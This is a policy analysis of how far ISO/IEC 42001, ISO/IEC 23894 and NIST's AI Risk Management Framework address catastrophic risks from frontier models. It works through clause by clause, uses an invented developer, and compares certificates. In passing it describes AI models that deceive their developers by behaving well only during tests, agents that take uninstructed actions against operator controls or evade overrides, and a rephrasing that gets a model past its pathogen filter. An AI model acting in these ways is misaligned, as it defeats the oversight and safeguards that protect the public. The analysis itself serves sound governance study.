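# Whether ISO/IEC and NIST risk standards address catastrophic risks from frontier AI models

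## What are these standards, and what would it mean for them to address catastrophic risk?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often manage its risks using general standards, documents in which experts have agreed on good practice. The three best known are ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first two are joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which are federations of national bodies. All three documents were published in 2023 and apply to AI of every sort, from software that sorts job applications to the large models behind chatbots. Whether they also address catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large and hard-to-reverse harm to society such as mass casualties,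 depends a good deal on what "address" means.

### The three documents

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it governs how an organisation runs its policies, roles, reviews and improvement but does not specify how safe its product must be. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), as it is formally titled, was published in December 2023 and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. ISO describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, and a company can use it alongside the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). An outside auditor can check a company against the requirements and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence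 management systems* (2025) sets rules for those auditors. They certify the organisation, and Danish Standards explains in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard deals with AI risks across a whole organisation rather than with the details of particular applications.

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) offers guidance to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. The same joint subcommittee published it in February 2023. It supplements ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), which sets out a common approach to any type of risk in any industry. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI where this was thought necessary. For the first three general principles, the entry reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". ISO states that organisations cannot use ISO 31000 for certification,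 though they can measure their own practice against it.

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, as the US Congress had directed in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST says that more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, and it is now revising the framework. The framework is voluntary, is meant for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, and does not set requirements for certification. Its four core functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers an organisation's risk management as a whole, while the other three can apply to a particular AI system at a particular stage of its life. NIST also issues profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology, sector or use. The best known, from July 2024, covers generative AI.

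### The steps of risk management

Whatever the field, risk management follows roughly the same course. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out its usual stages, which they adapt from ISO 31000. A town that opens a public swimming pool would go through them like this:

1. Set the scope and the criteria. The town decides that it will consider everyone inside the fence during opening hours. It also chooses its risk criteria, the terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is. One might be that a lifeguard must be able to reach any swimmer within 20 seconds.
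2. Identify the risks. Staff list what could go wrong: a child drowns, someone slips on wet tiles, chlorine leaks from the pump room.
3. Analyse them. For each item the staff estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be, given the precautions already in place.
4. Evaluate them. They compare the results with the criteria. If a lifeguard needs 35 seconds to reach the far end of the deep pool, that risk is too high.
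5. Treat them. The town hires a second lifeguard or closes the far end. What remains afterwards is the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.
6. Monitor. The staff log near misses, and go back to an earlier step when the log or a change in the pool gives them reason to.

The first step is especially important. If the town had chosen two minutes as its criterion, it could have carried out the other five steps perfectly and still run a dangerous pool. A standard that prescribes all six steps but lets the town choose the criterion improves the town's procedure, and perhaps its safety, but does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

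### Two definitions of risk

The list also doesn't specify what counts as a risk, and the international standards define it differently. In ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, for better or worse, and a consequence is an outcome that affects its objectives. For the town, a rainy July that keeps swimmers away is a risk, and so is a heatwave that doubles ticket sales. A drowning is also a risk, because the town wants to run a safe pool and avoid lawsuits.

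The rival definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which is guidance on safety for people who draft standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, the rainy July is no longer a risk, but the drowning still is, regardless of its effect on the town's budget.

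The first definition measures risk against the organisation's own objectives, so injury to an outsider counts only to the extent that it affects those objectives. The second measures the injury itself. For small accidents this may make little practical difference, since a firm that hurts its customers usually suffers for it. For very large accidents the two measures can differ greatly, because the harm to others can exceed everything the company has to lose.

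Take a developer worth $10 billion whose model has, let us suppose, a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster that would do $1,000 billion of damage. If the company's objectives are purely financial, its expected loss is a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million. The expected damage to everybody is a thousandth of $1,000 billion, or $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million and removes the danger looks like a waste of money on the first reckoning and cheap at the price on the second. (Neither document tells its users to multiply probability by severity. Multiplication is only the simplest way of combining them.)

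ISO 31000 need not lead to reckless decisions, because an organisation may adopt public safety as one of its objectives. If it does so in earnest, its risk calculation will give much the same answer as one under Guide 51. But the protection of outsiders then depends on the objectives the organisation chose, whereas Guide 51 includes it in the definition of risk. The standards differ similarly on how much risk is acceptable. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", although it also allows for cost and technical feasibility. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to establish its own criteria.

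A further difference is that ISO 31000 defines risk treatment broadly enough to include passing a risk on to someone else, as an insurance policy does, or accepting it. Insurance helps the town after a drowning but does not protect the swimmer. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues prefer "mitigation", which they reserve for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, and they give Guide 51 priority over ISO 31000 on matters of content.

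The AI standards favour the organisational definition of risk without fully adopting it. ISO/IEC 23894 takes its vocabulary from ISO 31000 and includes a note that the two meanings of "risk" often cause confusion. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty". India has adopted that standard unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) includes a note that lets each organisation choose a view of risk suited to its context, with Guide 51's definition as one permitted choice. Two developers could therefore both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while meaning different things by "risk".

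### Frontier models and three kinds of risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and may have capabilities that threaten public safety. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, once more capable models appear. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) includes the possibility of severe risk to public safety in its definition, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses the term more loosely for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks.

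Generality matters because risk management begins by defining what a product is for. A narrow AI system, built for a single task such as reading X-rays, has a clear purpose, but a frontier model does not. Its abilities vary with the instructions it receives and with the tools and software that other companies attach to it, often after release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow systems, and most of the work on such standards came before general-purpose AI. This is a judgement about what the drafters had in mind, but the wording of both documents covers AI in general.

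The first of the three kinds of risk at issue is dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could contribute to severe harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. In Guide 51's terms, a dangerous capability is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. It causes harm only when something else happens, and the other two kinds of risk describe what that might be.

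Severe misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause large-scale harm. Safety standards have long included a related idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Guide 51 tells drafters to consider. It means use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Guide 51's examples of the people concerned are the elderly, children and persons with disabilities, which suggests that the term was meant for accidental harm more than deliberate attacks. Attempts to misuse a powerful model are arguably now predictable, however, so the wording of the definition could cover them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

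Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. An official definition of something close to this appeared in October 2026, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies. A "control incident", in their definition, occurs when AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures by which an operator limits their task or keeps them under human oversight. The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, and that condition separates a control incident from misuse. It is still a broader category than loss of control, since operators may notice such an incident within minutes and shut the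 agents down. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where older documents have "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, attributes the new wording in federal documents to an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

Developers have published their own policies for these dangers, called frontier safety frameworks, which tie dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta all have one. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards or a halt.

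### Four tests

The claim that a standard "addresses" catastrophic risk can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about it may have different meanings in mind.

The easiest test to pass is whether the risk is in scope. The document's wording only has to cover the risk, so that an organisation applying it conscientiously would have reason to consider, for example, whether its model could help start an epidemic.

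One test of whether a standard addresses a catastrophic risk is whether it names that risk. Guide 51 distinguishes between a drafting committee assessing known hazards itself and writing the results into the standard, as happens with standards for particular products, and leaving the assessment to the standard's users. When users do the assessment, they may fail to think of a hazard. Naming biological weapons or loss of control in the text prevents users from overlooking them.

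One test is whether the standard sets a limit. The limit may be a capability threshold or a risk tolerance, which is the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer may accept before it must act. An instruction to establish criteria does not pass this test, as the example of the two-minute lifeguard shows.

Someone other than the developer should check compliance, and what they examine matters. An auditor who certifies a management system examines whether the company has a process and follows it. Testing the model for dangerous capabilities is a separate check, and a company can pass either one without undergoing the other.

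A document can do well on the later tests and still fall short on the last. A developer's own framework may name a danger and set a threshold for it, yet let the developer decide how much outsiders get to see. General standards are more likely to pass only the test of scope. If a town's entire safety code for its pool were "The operator shall identify and manage risks to bathers," drowning would be in scope. But the code doesn't mention drowning, so an operator who has considered only slippery tiles may believe the job is done. It also sets no minimum number of lifeguards and provides for no inspector. If the operator were an AI developer and the bathers were society, the same sentence would cover an engineered pandemic in the same way.

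## What do the ISO/IEC standards require of a developer whose model may be dangerous?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to consider the harm its models could do to society, decide how much of that risk is acceptable, act on that decision and keep records of it. Because the developer decides what is acceptable, it can learn that its model is dangerous, release it and still conform to the standard, provided that it follows its own procedure.

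The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 dates from 2023. ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in June 2026. European standards bodies have adopted the same text, and the Slovenian version, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), came out in May. IEC's catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology* (2023), still listed the 2023 edition in March 2026.

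### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints in full. Under clause 4, a developer must decide and write down what its management system will cover. It must determine which internal and external issues matter to its purpose, who its interested parties are and which of their requirements it will address. It must also determine its role, such as "producer" (which includes developers and testers) or "provider" of products and services.

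Those boundaries can leave out part of the company. If the system covers only the division that sells a chatbot, the standard's definitions make that division "the organization" and its heads "top management". The researchers who train the next model may be outside it. Clause 4 also requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but there is no equivalent requirement for weapons or loss of control.

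Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy, assign responsibilities and supply resources. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose and commit it to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones. A developer that releases a model when a statute forbids it therefore breaks its own policy as well as the law. Under the guidance in Annex B, the policy should also reflect the level of risk the AI systems pose and the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take.

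Clause 6 matters most for a dangerous model. Clause 6.1.1 requires the developer to establish criteria that help it distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it sets no numerical threshold and lists no outcomes that every developer must treat as unacceptable. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that produces "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. The developer must identify risks, estimate their consequences and (where applicable) their realistic likelihood, compare the results with its criteria, and decide which risks to treat first.

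In that process, risk analysis is broader than risk identification. When analysing a risk, the developer must assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. But it only has to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and it writes those objectives. A company whose objectives were accuracy and customer satisfaction could complete the identification step without considering the risk of an epidemic.

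Under Clause 6.1.3, the developer chooses how to treat each risk, determines the controls it needs, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A to make sure it has omitted nothing necessary. It lists the controls in a statement of applicability and justifies what it has included and left out. It may leave out a control because the risk assessment did not show a need for it. "Designated management" must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The clause does not specify how senior these managers must be or whether they may belong to the team that wants to launch the product, and it does not limit how much risk they may accept.

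A developer is most likely to identify a catastrophic risk in the impact assessment that clause 6.1.4 requires. It must determine how the deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" of its system could affect individuals, groups and societies, document the results, and consider them in the risk assessment. This makes up for much of the weakness in 6.1.2, because even a company that cares only about accuracy has to ask what people could predictably do with its model. The assessment must also cover the consequences of development, which include accidents inside the laboratory.

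Under 6.1.4, the developer must consider the result, but it does not have to change its plans in response or publish the assessment. It can share the result "where appropriate" with interested parties that it has defined itself.

ISO and IEC issued separate guidance on these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in 2025. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* matches the headings of a draft of that guidance to parts of NIST's own framework. The draft has headings for a system's capabilities, its unintended uses, its failures and the impact of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a careful assessor could record almost any danger under them. It also includes an approval process. However, NIST matched none of the headings to its Manage function, which covers how an organisation responds to the risks it has found. The guidance helps a developer describe harms more thoroughly, but it does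 not specify when the developer should stop.

Clause 8 covers carrying out these plans. The developer must assess risks at intervals it sets and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur, and must assess impacts on nearly the same schedule. A much more capable model would presumably be a significant change, but the clause does not define the term or tie it to any measure of capability. The developer must also carry out its treatment plan, verify that the plan works and revise it if it does not.

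Clause 9 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors, who must be objective and impartial, check whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, including any rules the developer has made part of the system. Top management then reviews the whole system. Under Clause 10, the developer must correct any nonconformity (a failure to fulfil a requirement), deal with its consequences and consider whether to remove its cause. Failing to assess the risks of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people is a nonconformity, but the danger the model poses is not in itself one.

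### The controls in the annexes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 reference controls in nine areas, including policies, data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. As Google notes on its compliance page, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A developer does not have to use every control in the annex and may design its own. Annex B gives guidance on each control, and the developer does not have to explain which parts of the guidance it ignored.

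Several of the controls would be useful against catastrophic risks. One calls for an assessment of societal impacts throughout a system's life. Another calls for a process for staff to report concerns, and the guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. The guidance on security mentions model stealing, which matters because a thief could run a dangerous model without the developer's safeguards. Before deployment, the developer must ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met. The guidance calls these release criteria and suggests tests, performance measures and management sign-offs. A developer could include a capability threshold in its release criteria, but the annexes do not supply one.

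How close the annexes come to naming the gravest dangers varies:

- **Misuse.** The guidance on societal impact recommends that developers analyse "how actors can misuse AI systems", and it includes national security among the areas that AI may affect. Its examples are refused loans, election interference, deepfakes and biased criminal justice. It mentions deaths, but from malfunctions in products such as self-driving cars. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons do not appear.
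- **Deceptive behaviour.** The annexes discuss people who spread misinformation with the help of AI. They do not discuss a model that misleads its own developers, for example by behaving well only during tests.
- **Loss of control.** The guidance recommends human reviewers with authority to override a system's decisions, and "controllability" appears in a list of matters to consider during design. All of this takes for granted that an override will work. No control deals with a system that evades one.

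NIST matched each part of its AI Risk Management Framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The only match for the part on setting risk tolerances was clause 6.1.1, under which the developer writes its own criteria. For the part on whether development or deployment should proceed, every match was in Annex B, which gives guidance on controls that a developer may decline to use.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

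ISO/IEC 42001 refers users to ISO/IEC 23894 for help deciding how much risk they are willing to take. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so its advice on defining risk criteria is not binding. According to introductory clauses in the ISO/IEC standards, the governing body, such as a board of directors, sets the organisation's overall risk appetite and leaves management to identify, assess and treat risks. An AI developer's board therefore decides how much risk is acceptable for everyone the model might harm.

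The document does broaden the information such a board would receive. It advises an organisation studying its surroundings to consider guidelines from governments, civil society and academia, AI-specific frameworks, technology trends, and the political and social implications of its systems. The organisation should also have structures for detecting emerging risks, uses and "actors", and should keep up with research. The document warns that historical information about AI can be limited. A developer that followed this advice conscientiously in 2026 would soon find published warnings about biological misuse and loss of control, and would know not to treat the absence of past disasters as proof of safety.

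The annexes are less helpful. The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* reproduces the headings of the two lists that organisations are meant to consult. The eleven objectives are accountability, AI expertise, the availability and quality of data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. The seven sources of risk are a complex environment, a lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and the readiness of the technology. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same headings and adds short descriptions.

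Help with a weapon would clearly conflict with the objective of safety. It is harder to place among the sources of risk, because all seven headings describe the system or its surroundings rather than a person with a harmful purpose. The closest match in the descriptions is data poisoning, in which someone attacks the system by corrupting the data it learns from, rather than using the system to attack others. A developer worried about loss of control could start from "level of automation", but the description in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions only that automation can affect safety, fairness or security. The entry on safety concerns whether a system endangers life "under defined conditions", so it depends on someone having thought of those conditions. The lists are not meant to be exhaustive, but a team that used them as a checklist could finish it without discussing any of the three dangers.

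### What a certificate shows

The meaning of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends first on its scope statement. According to *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, by the audit firm Sensiba, this statement describes the roles, systems and activities under review and the departments and locations concerned. In a typical example, the certificate of the business software company ServiceNow is limited to the management system behind "ServiceNow AI", in the roles of producer and provider, and in accordance with a dated version of the company's statement of applicability. A reader would also need the statement of applicability to find out which controls the company had adopted.

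Within the scope, the auditor looks for evidence that the organisation meets the requirements: that it has criteria, that it carried out assessments when they were due, and that the right manager accepted the residual risk. The assessment process has to yield valid results, so a good auditor could challenge an impact assessment that ignored an obvious misuse. How often this happens will depend on the auditor's knowledge and time. According to an unsigned web summary of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, covers auditors' competence, the calculation of audit time and certification documents. An auditor with a background in information security may still struggle to judge a developer's claims about pathogens.

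At least four companies that develop or sell frontier models report having an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received one from Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and covers consumer products on a separate page. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broader management system, which covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models" in its role as producer and provider. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of audits for each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

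Google's certified services are Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. One Microsoft certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, including the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version as within the scope of certification.

These scopes mostly follow what the companies sell. That may suit customers, but some of the gravest risks could arise earlier, while a developer is training a model or using it internally. OpenAI's scope refers to models and to its role as producer, which suggests that its management system also covers development. A list of named products gives less assurance that development is covered.

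Anthropic and Microsoft also describe their certificates differently. Anthropic calls its certificate independent validation that it has a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", which is close to what an audit of a management system can establish. Microsoft says its certification demonstrates that the models and Security Copilot themselves "prioritize responsible innovation", which an audit of procedures alone could not establish.

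### An invented example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose Larkspur, a fictional developer, holds a certificate covering its chatbot and the models behind it. Before releasing a new model, Larkspur asks people with no training in biology to plan how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Those with access to the model get much further than those with only a search engine, and outside biologists confirm that the model's help is real.

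A new model is a significant change, so clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require new risk and impact assessments. The misuse is foreseeable because Larkspur's own volunteers rehearsed it in the trial. Under clause 6.1.4, Larkspur must therefore record that the model could contribute to mass casualties and consider this in the risk assessment. If it left the finding out, an auditor who learned of the trial would have good grounds for reporting a nonconformity.

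Larkspur's staff next estimate the consequences and likelihood, as 6.1.2 requires. They rate the harm as extreme and the likelihood as low, because few people have both the desire to start an epidemic and a laboratory. They then compare the result with the criteria the company wrote under 6.1.1, and the outcome depends on those criteria.

Larkspur may have a written rule against releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a weapon of mass casualties. Releasing such a model would then break the company's own rule. Clause 9 would require the internal auditors to report the breach, and clause 10 would require Larkspur to correct it. If Larkspur refused, it could lose its certificate.

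Larkspur may instead have adopted a scoring table, as many companies do. Staff rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them, and management may accept any score below 10 if there are safeguards. An engineered epidemic, rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, scores 5. A persistent billing error, rated 4 and 3, scores 12 and goes to the top of the list. Clause 6 does not rule out such a table.

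Larkspur chooses its safeguards under clause 6.1.3. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter for questions about pathogens. It compares these measures with Annex A and records its choices in the statement of applicability. The head of product, whom Larkspur has designated to do so, approves the plan and accepts the residual risk. Because Larkspur has adopted the control on deployment, it must also meet "appropriate requirements" before release. It has defined these as a completed safety report and two signatures, and it has both, so it puts the model on sale.

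A month later, outsiders find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter. Clause 8.3 requires Larkspur to review the safeguard, revalidate it and update the treatment plan. The clause requires the company to withdraw the model in the meantime only if Larkspur's own plan does. The company still conforms if its staff carry out and document the review.

A company with the strict rule might be able to swap it for the scoring table after seeing the results of the trial, because Clause 6.3 requires only that it change its management system "in a planned manner". An auditor might object that assessments before and after the change are no longer comparable, or that the new criteria do not fit the AI policy. Both objections have some merit. But top management also writes the policy, and if it amended the policy too and recorded its reasons, the auditor would have little basis for objecting.

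Larkspur could therefore release the model and keep its certificate. A certification body might be reluctant to renew the certificate, but it would need to identify a requirement that Larkspur had failed to meet, and the model's danger alone would not be enough. Concealing the trial, skipping an assessment or ignoring the company's own release criteria would count. Breaking the law might also count, given the commitment in clause 5 to meet applicable requirements.

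### The case for the standard

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could fairly reply that the Larkspur with the scoring table is badly run, and that no management standard would have fixed it. The clauses are quite useful to a developer that takes the danger seriously. The impact assessment is a requirement, not an optional control, and it covers harm to societies from foreseeable misuse. Because the clause does not name particular weapons, it also covers dangers that nobody had thought to list in 2023.

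Words such as "appropriate" also allow a cautious developer to decide that its requirements before deployment include tests by outside biologists, strong protection against theft of the model and a vote of the board. Once it had written these into its management system, its internal auditors would have to check them and an external auditor could ask for the evidence. The standard would then subject the company's published promises to regular audits, which a frontier safety framework may lack. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 notes that organisations can combine the standard with "generally accepted frameworks". Anthropic presents its certification as building on its existing safety work, including its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its announcement does not specify whether the auditors examined the thresholds in that policy.

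This defence is convincing about what a good developer could do with the standard. But the strict Larkspur and the lax one would hold the same certificate, and a customer or a government would find it hard to tell them apart. The developer has to make its AI policy and controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". No clause requires it to publish its risk criteria, so either Larkspur could refuse to show them to an outsider who asked.

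## What does NIST's guidance say about catastrophic risk?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework says an organisation should stop developing and deploying an AI system when catastrophic risks are present, an instruction that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so in practice a developer decides when the instruction applies to it. NIST has since written in more detail about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions, but it has not set a risk limit that applies to every developer.

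### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into 72 subcategories, each describing a result that an organisation should bring about. Users may adopt some or all of the subcategories, which NIST does not intend as a checklist. Once they have governance in place, they may perform the functions in any order. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests optional actions for achieving the results.

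Larkspur, the fictional developer whose new model helps novices plan the production of a pathogen, would apply the framework's govern function by setting up policies, roles and training. Its executive leaders would take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI (Govern 2.3). ISO/IEC 42001 is looser on this point, since it let Larkspur's head of product accept the residual risk.

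Larkspur would identify the danger under the map function. For Map 1.1, it would document the model's purpose, its expected users and settings, and its possible effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. A company that did this seriously could hardly leave out an epidemic, whatever its objectives. Larkspur would also document its assumptions, for example that users cannot get around the model's refusals.

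For Map 5.1, Larkspur records the likelihood and magnitude of each effect. NIST suggests using evidence such as past uses of AI in similar contexts and public incident reports. These help little with a disaster that has never happened, but NIST also allows "other data", which would include Larkspur's trial with volunteers.

Map 1.5 is a single sentence: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Larkspur chooses how much risk it will tolerate and writes it down. The subcategory sets no maximum and does not mention publication or outside approval. After completing the map function, Larkspur should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the model.

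Next, Larkspur measures the risks, starting with the most significant. Measure 2.6 comes closest to a safety limit, because Larkspur has to demonstrate that the system it plans to deploy is safe and that the residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". But that tolerance is whatever Larkspur wrote down under Map 1.5. Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metrics yet. Loss of control is arguably one of these, since a model that would evade its operators might behave perfectly during a test. For such risks, NIST expects organisations only to have "considered" ways of tracking them.

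Under Manage 1.1, Larkspur determines whether the model achieves its purposes and whether "its development or deployment should proceed". Larkspur has to decide, but it satisfies the subcategory whether or not it chooses to proceed. Under Manage 1.3, it can respond to a high-priority risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it, so it may accept even the risk it ranks highest.

Manage 2.4 is the subcategory most relevant to loss of control. It requires an organisation to have working mechanisms, and people who know their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Like the annexes of ISO/IEC 42001, it is written on the assumption that the system will not resist. Researchers at UC Berkeley have since written advice on frontier models for many of these subcategories.

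### When to stop

In *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its framework, NIST writes that where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST's examples of unacceptable levels are when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". In the same chapter, NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

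Catastrophic risk is the most demanding of the examples because it can be present for years before anything happens, whereas imminent impacts and actual harms both depend on something going wrong now or very soon. The instruction also covers development, so it could apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Read on its own, the instruction looks like a limit NIST has set for everyone.

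It is hard to decide when a catastrophic risk is "present". The framework defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, but NIST attaches no number to "catastrophic" or "present". Suppose Larkspur's advisers estimate a one-in-10,000 chance that the model will contribute to an epidemic in its first year on sale. A cautious director could quote the framework to argue that Larkspur should stop, because the outcome would be a catastrophe and so a catastrophic risk is present. The sales director could also quote it to argue that the risk is acceptable, because it is below the one-in-1,000 tolerance Larkspur documented under Map 1.5.

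Probably no frontier developer could continue if any chance above zero counted. If the chance has to exceed some level, somebody has to choose that level. NIST advises that where no established guidelines exist, "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance". The cautious director could reply that one in 1,000 is not a reasonable tolerance for an epidemic, and most people would probably agree. But NIST does not define "reasonable" either, and because the framework is voluntary, no inspector would decide whether the developer's tolerance is reasonable.

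NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This definition fits Larkspur poorly, because the public would bear most of the risk of an epidemic. NIST recognises that laws, industry norms, communities and policy makers can influence tolerance. It also acknowledges that a framework of this kind may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts until people have worked out how to specify tolerances for AI. Those contexts plausibly include a model that might help start an epidemic.

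The instruction is also easy to miss because it comes in a passage about setting priorities, and the word "catastrophic" does not appear in the Core. A compliance team that worked only from the Core's 72 subcategories would find Manage 1.1, which leaves open whether to proceed, but would not learn that NIST had already suggested an answer for the worst cases.

Even so, a worried employee or board member can point to a published government text that recommends stopping. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent recommendation. While NIST was still developing the framework, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed guidance on catastrophic risks to accompany it.

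### The Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) of July 2024 applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. According to NIST text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, a profile is based on the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". Users therefore still set their own risk tolerance, but the profile gives them a list of twelve risks to consider.

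Most of the twelve are familiar problems with chatbots and image generators:

- false statements made with confidence, which NIST calls confabulation
- violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental costs
- bias
- unhealthy relationships between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance
- misinformation
- weaknesses in information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
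- faults in components from other suppliers

The remaining risk is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities. The profile lists it first only because the order is alphabetical.

The CBRN entry covers models that make it easier to obtain or put together knowledge useful for such weapons. NIST was fairly reassuring about the models of the time. It cited research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did, and it noted that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. It was more concerned about specialised biological design tools, which might help someone design a new agent, and it recommended continued monitoring. NIST based its reassurance on models available by mid-2024, and developers have long since surpassed all of them.

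In its entry on information security, NIST also warns that generative AI could lower the barriers to cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses.

The profile attaches suggested actions to the framework's subcategories, and several would be useful to a frontier developer. Before developing a highly capable model, an organisation should have a plan to test periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities, and a policy for responding to the results. It should set minimum thresholds as part of its deployment decision, though NIST does not supply them. It should also have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and criteria for deactivating systems in line with its risk tolerances. These suggestions put halting and deactivation into the guidance that a compliance team would use.

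Loss of control is not among the profile's twelve risks. The entry called "Human-AI Configuration" covers people who trust a system too much or too little, or become attached to it, but not systems that work against their operators. NIST explained that it had limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That choice was defensible in 2024, but NIST has since co-written guidance on incidents in which agents override their operators' controls.

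### The drafts on misuse

NIST's most detailed work on catastrophic misuse is a set of draft guidelines called NIST AI 800-1. The US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST, wrote them for developers of "dual-use foundation models", a term that covers roughly the same models as "frontier models". The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came out in July 2024, and an expanded draft with the same title followed in January 2025.

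Both drafts have seven objectives. In the January version, a developer identifies how people might misuse its model, plans how to manage that risk, protects the model from unauthorised access, measures the risk, mitigates it before deployment, monitors for misuse afterwards and discloses its practices. The developer starts identifying risks by writing threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, for what tasks and with what harm. One profile might describe a lone actor with little scientific training who uses a model to plan the release of a pathogen.

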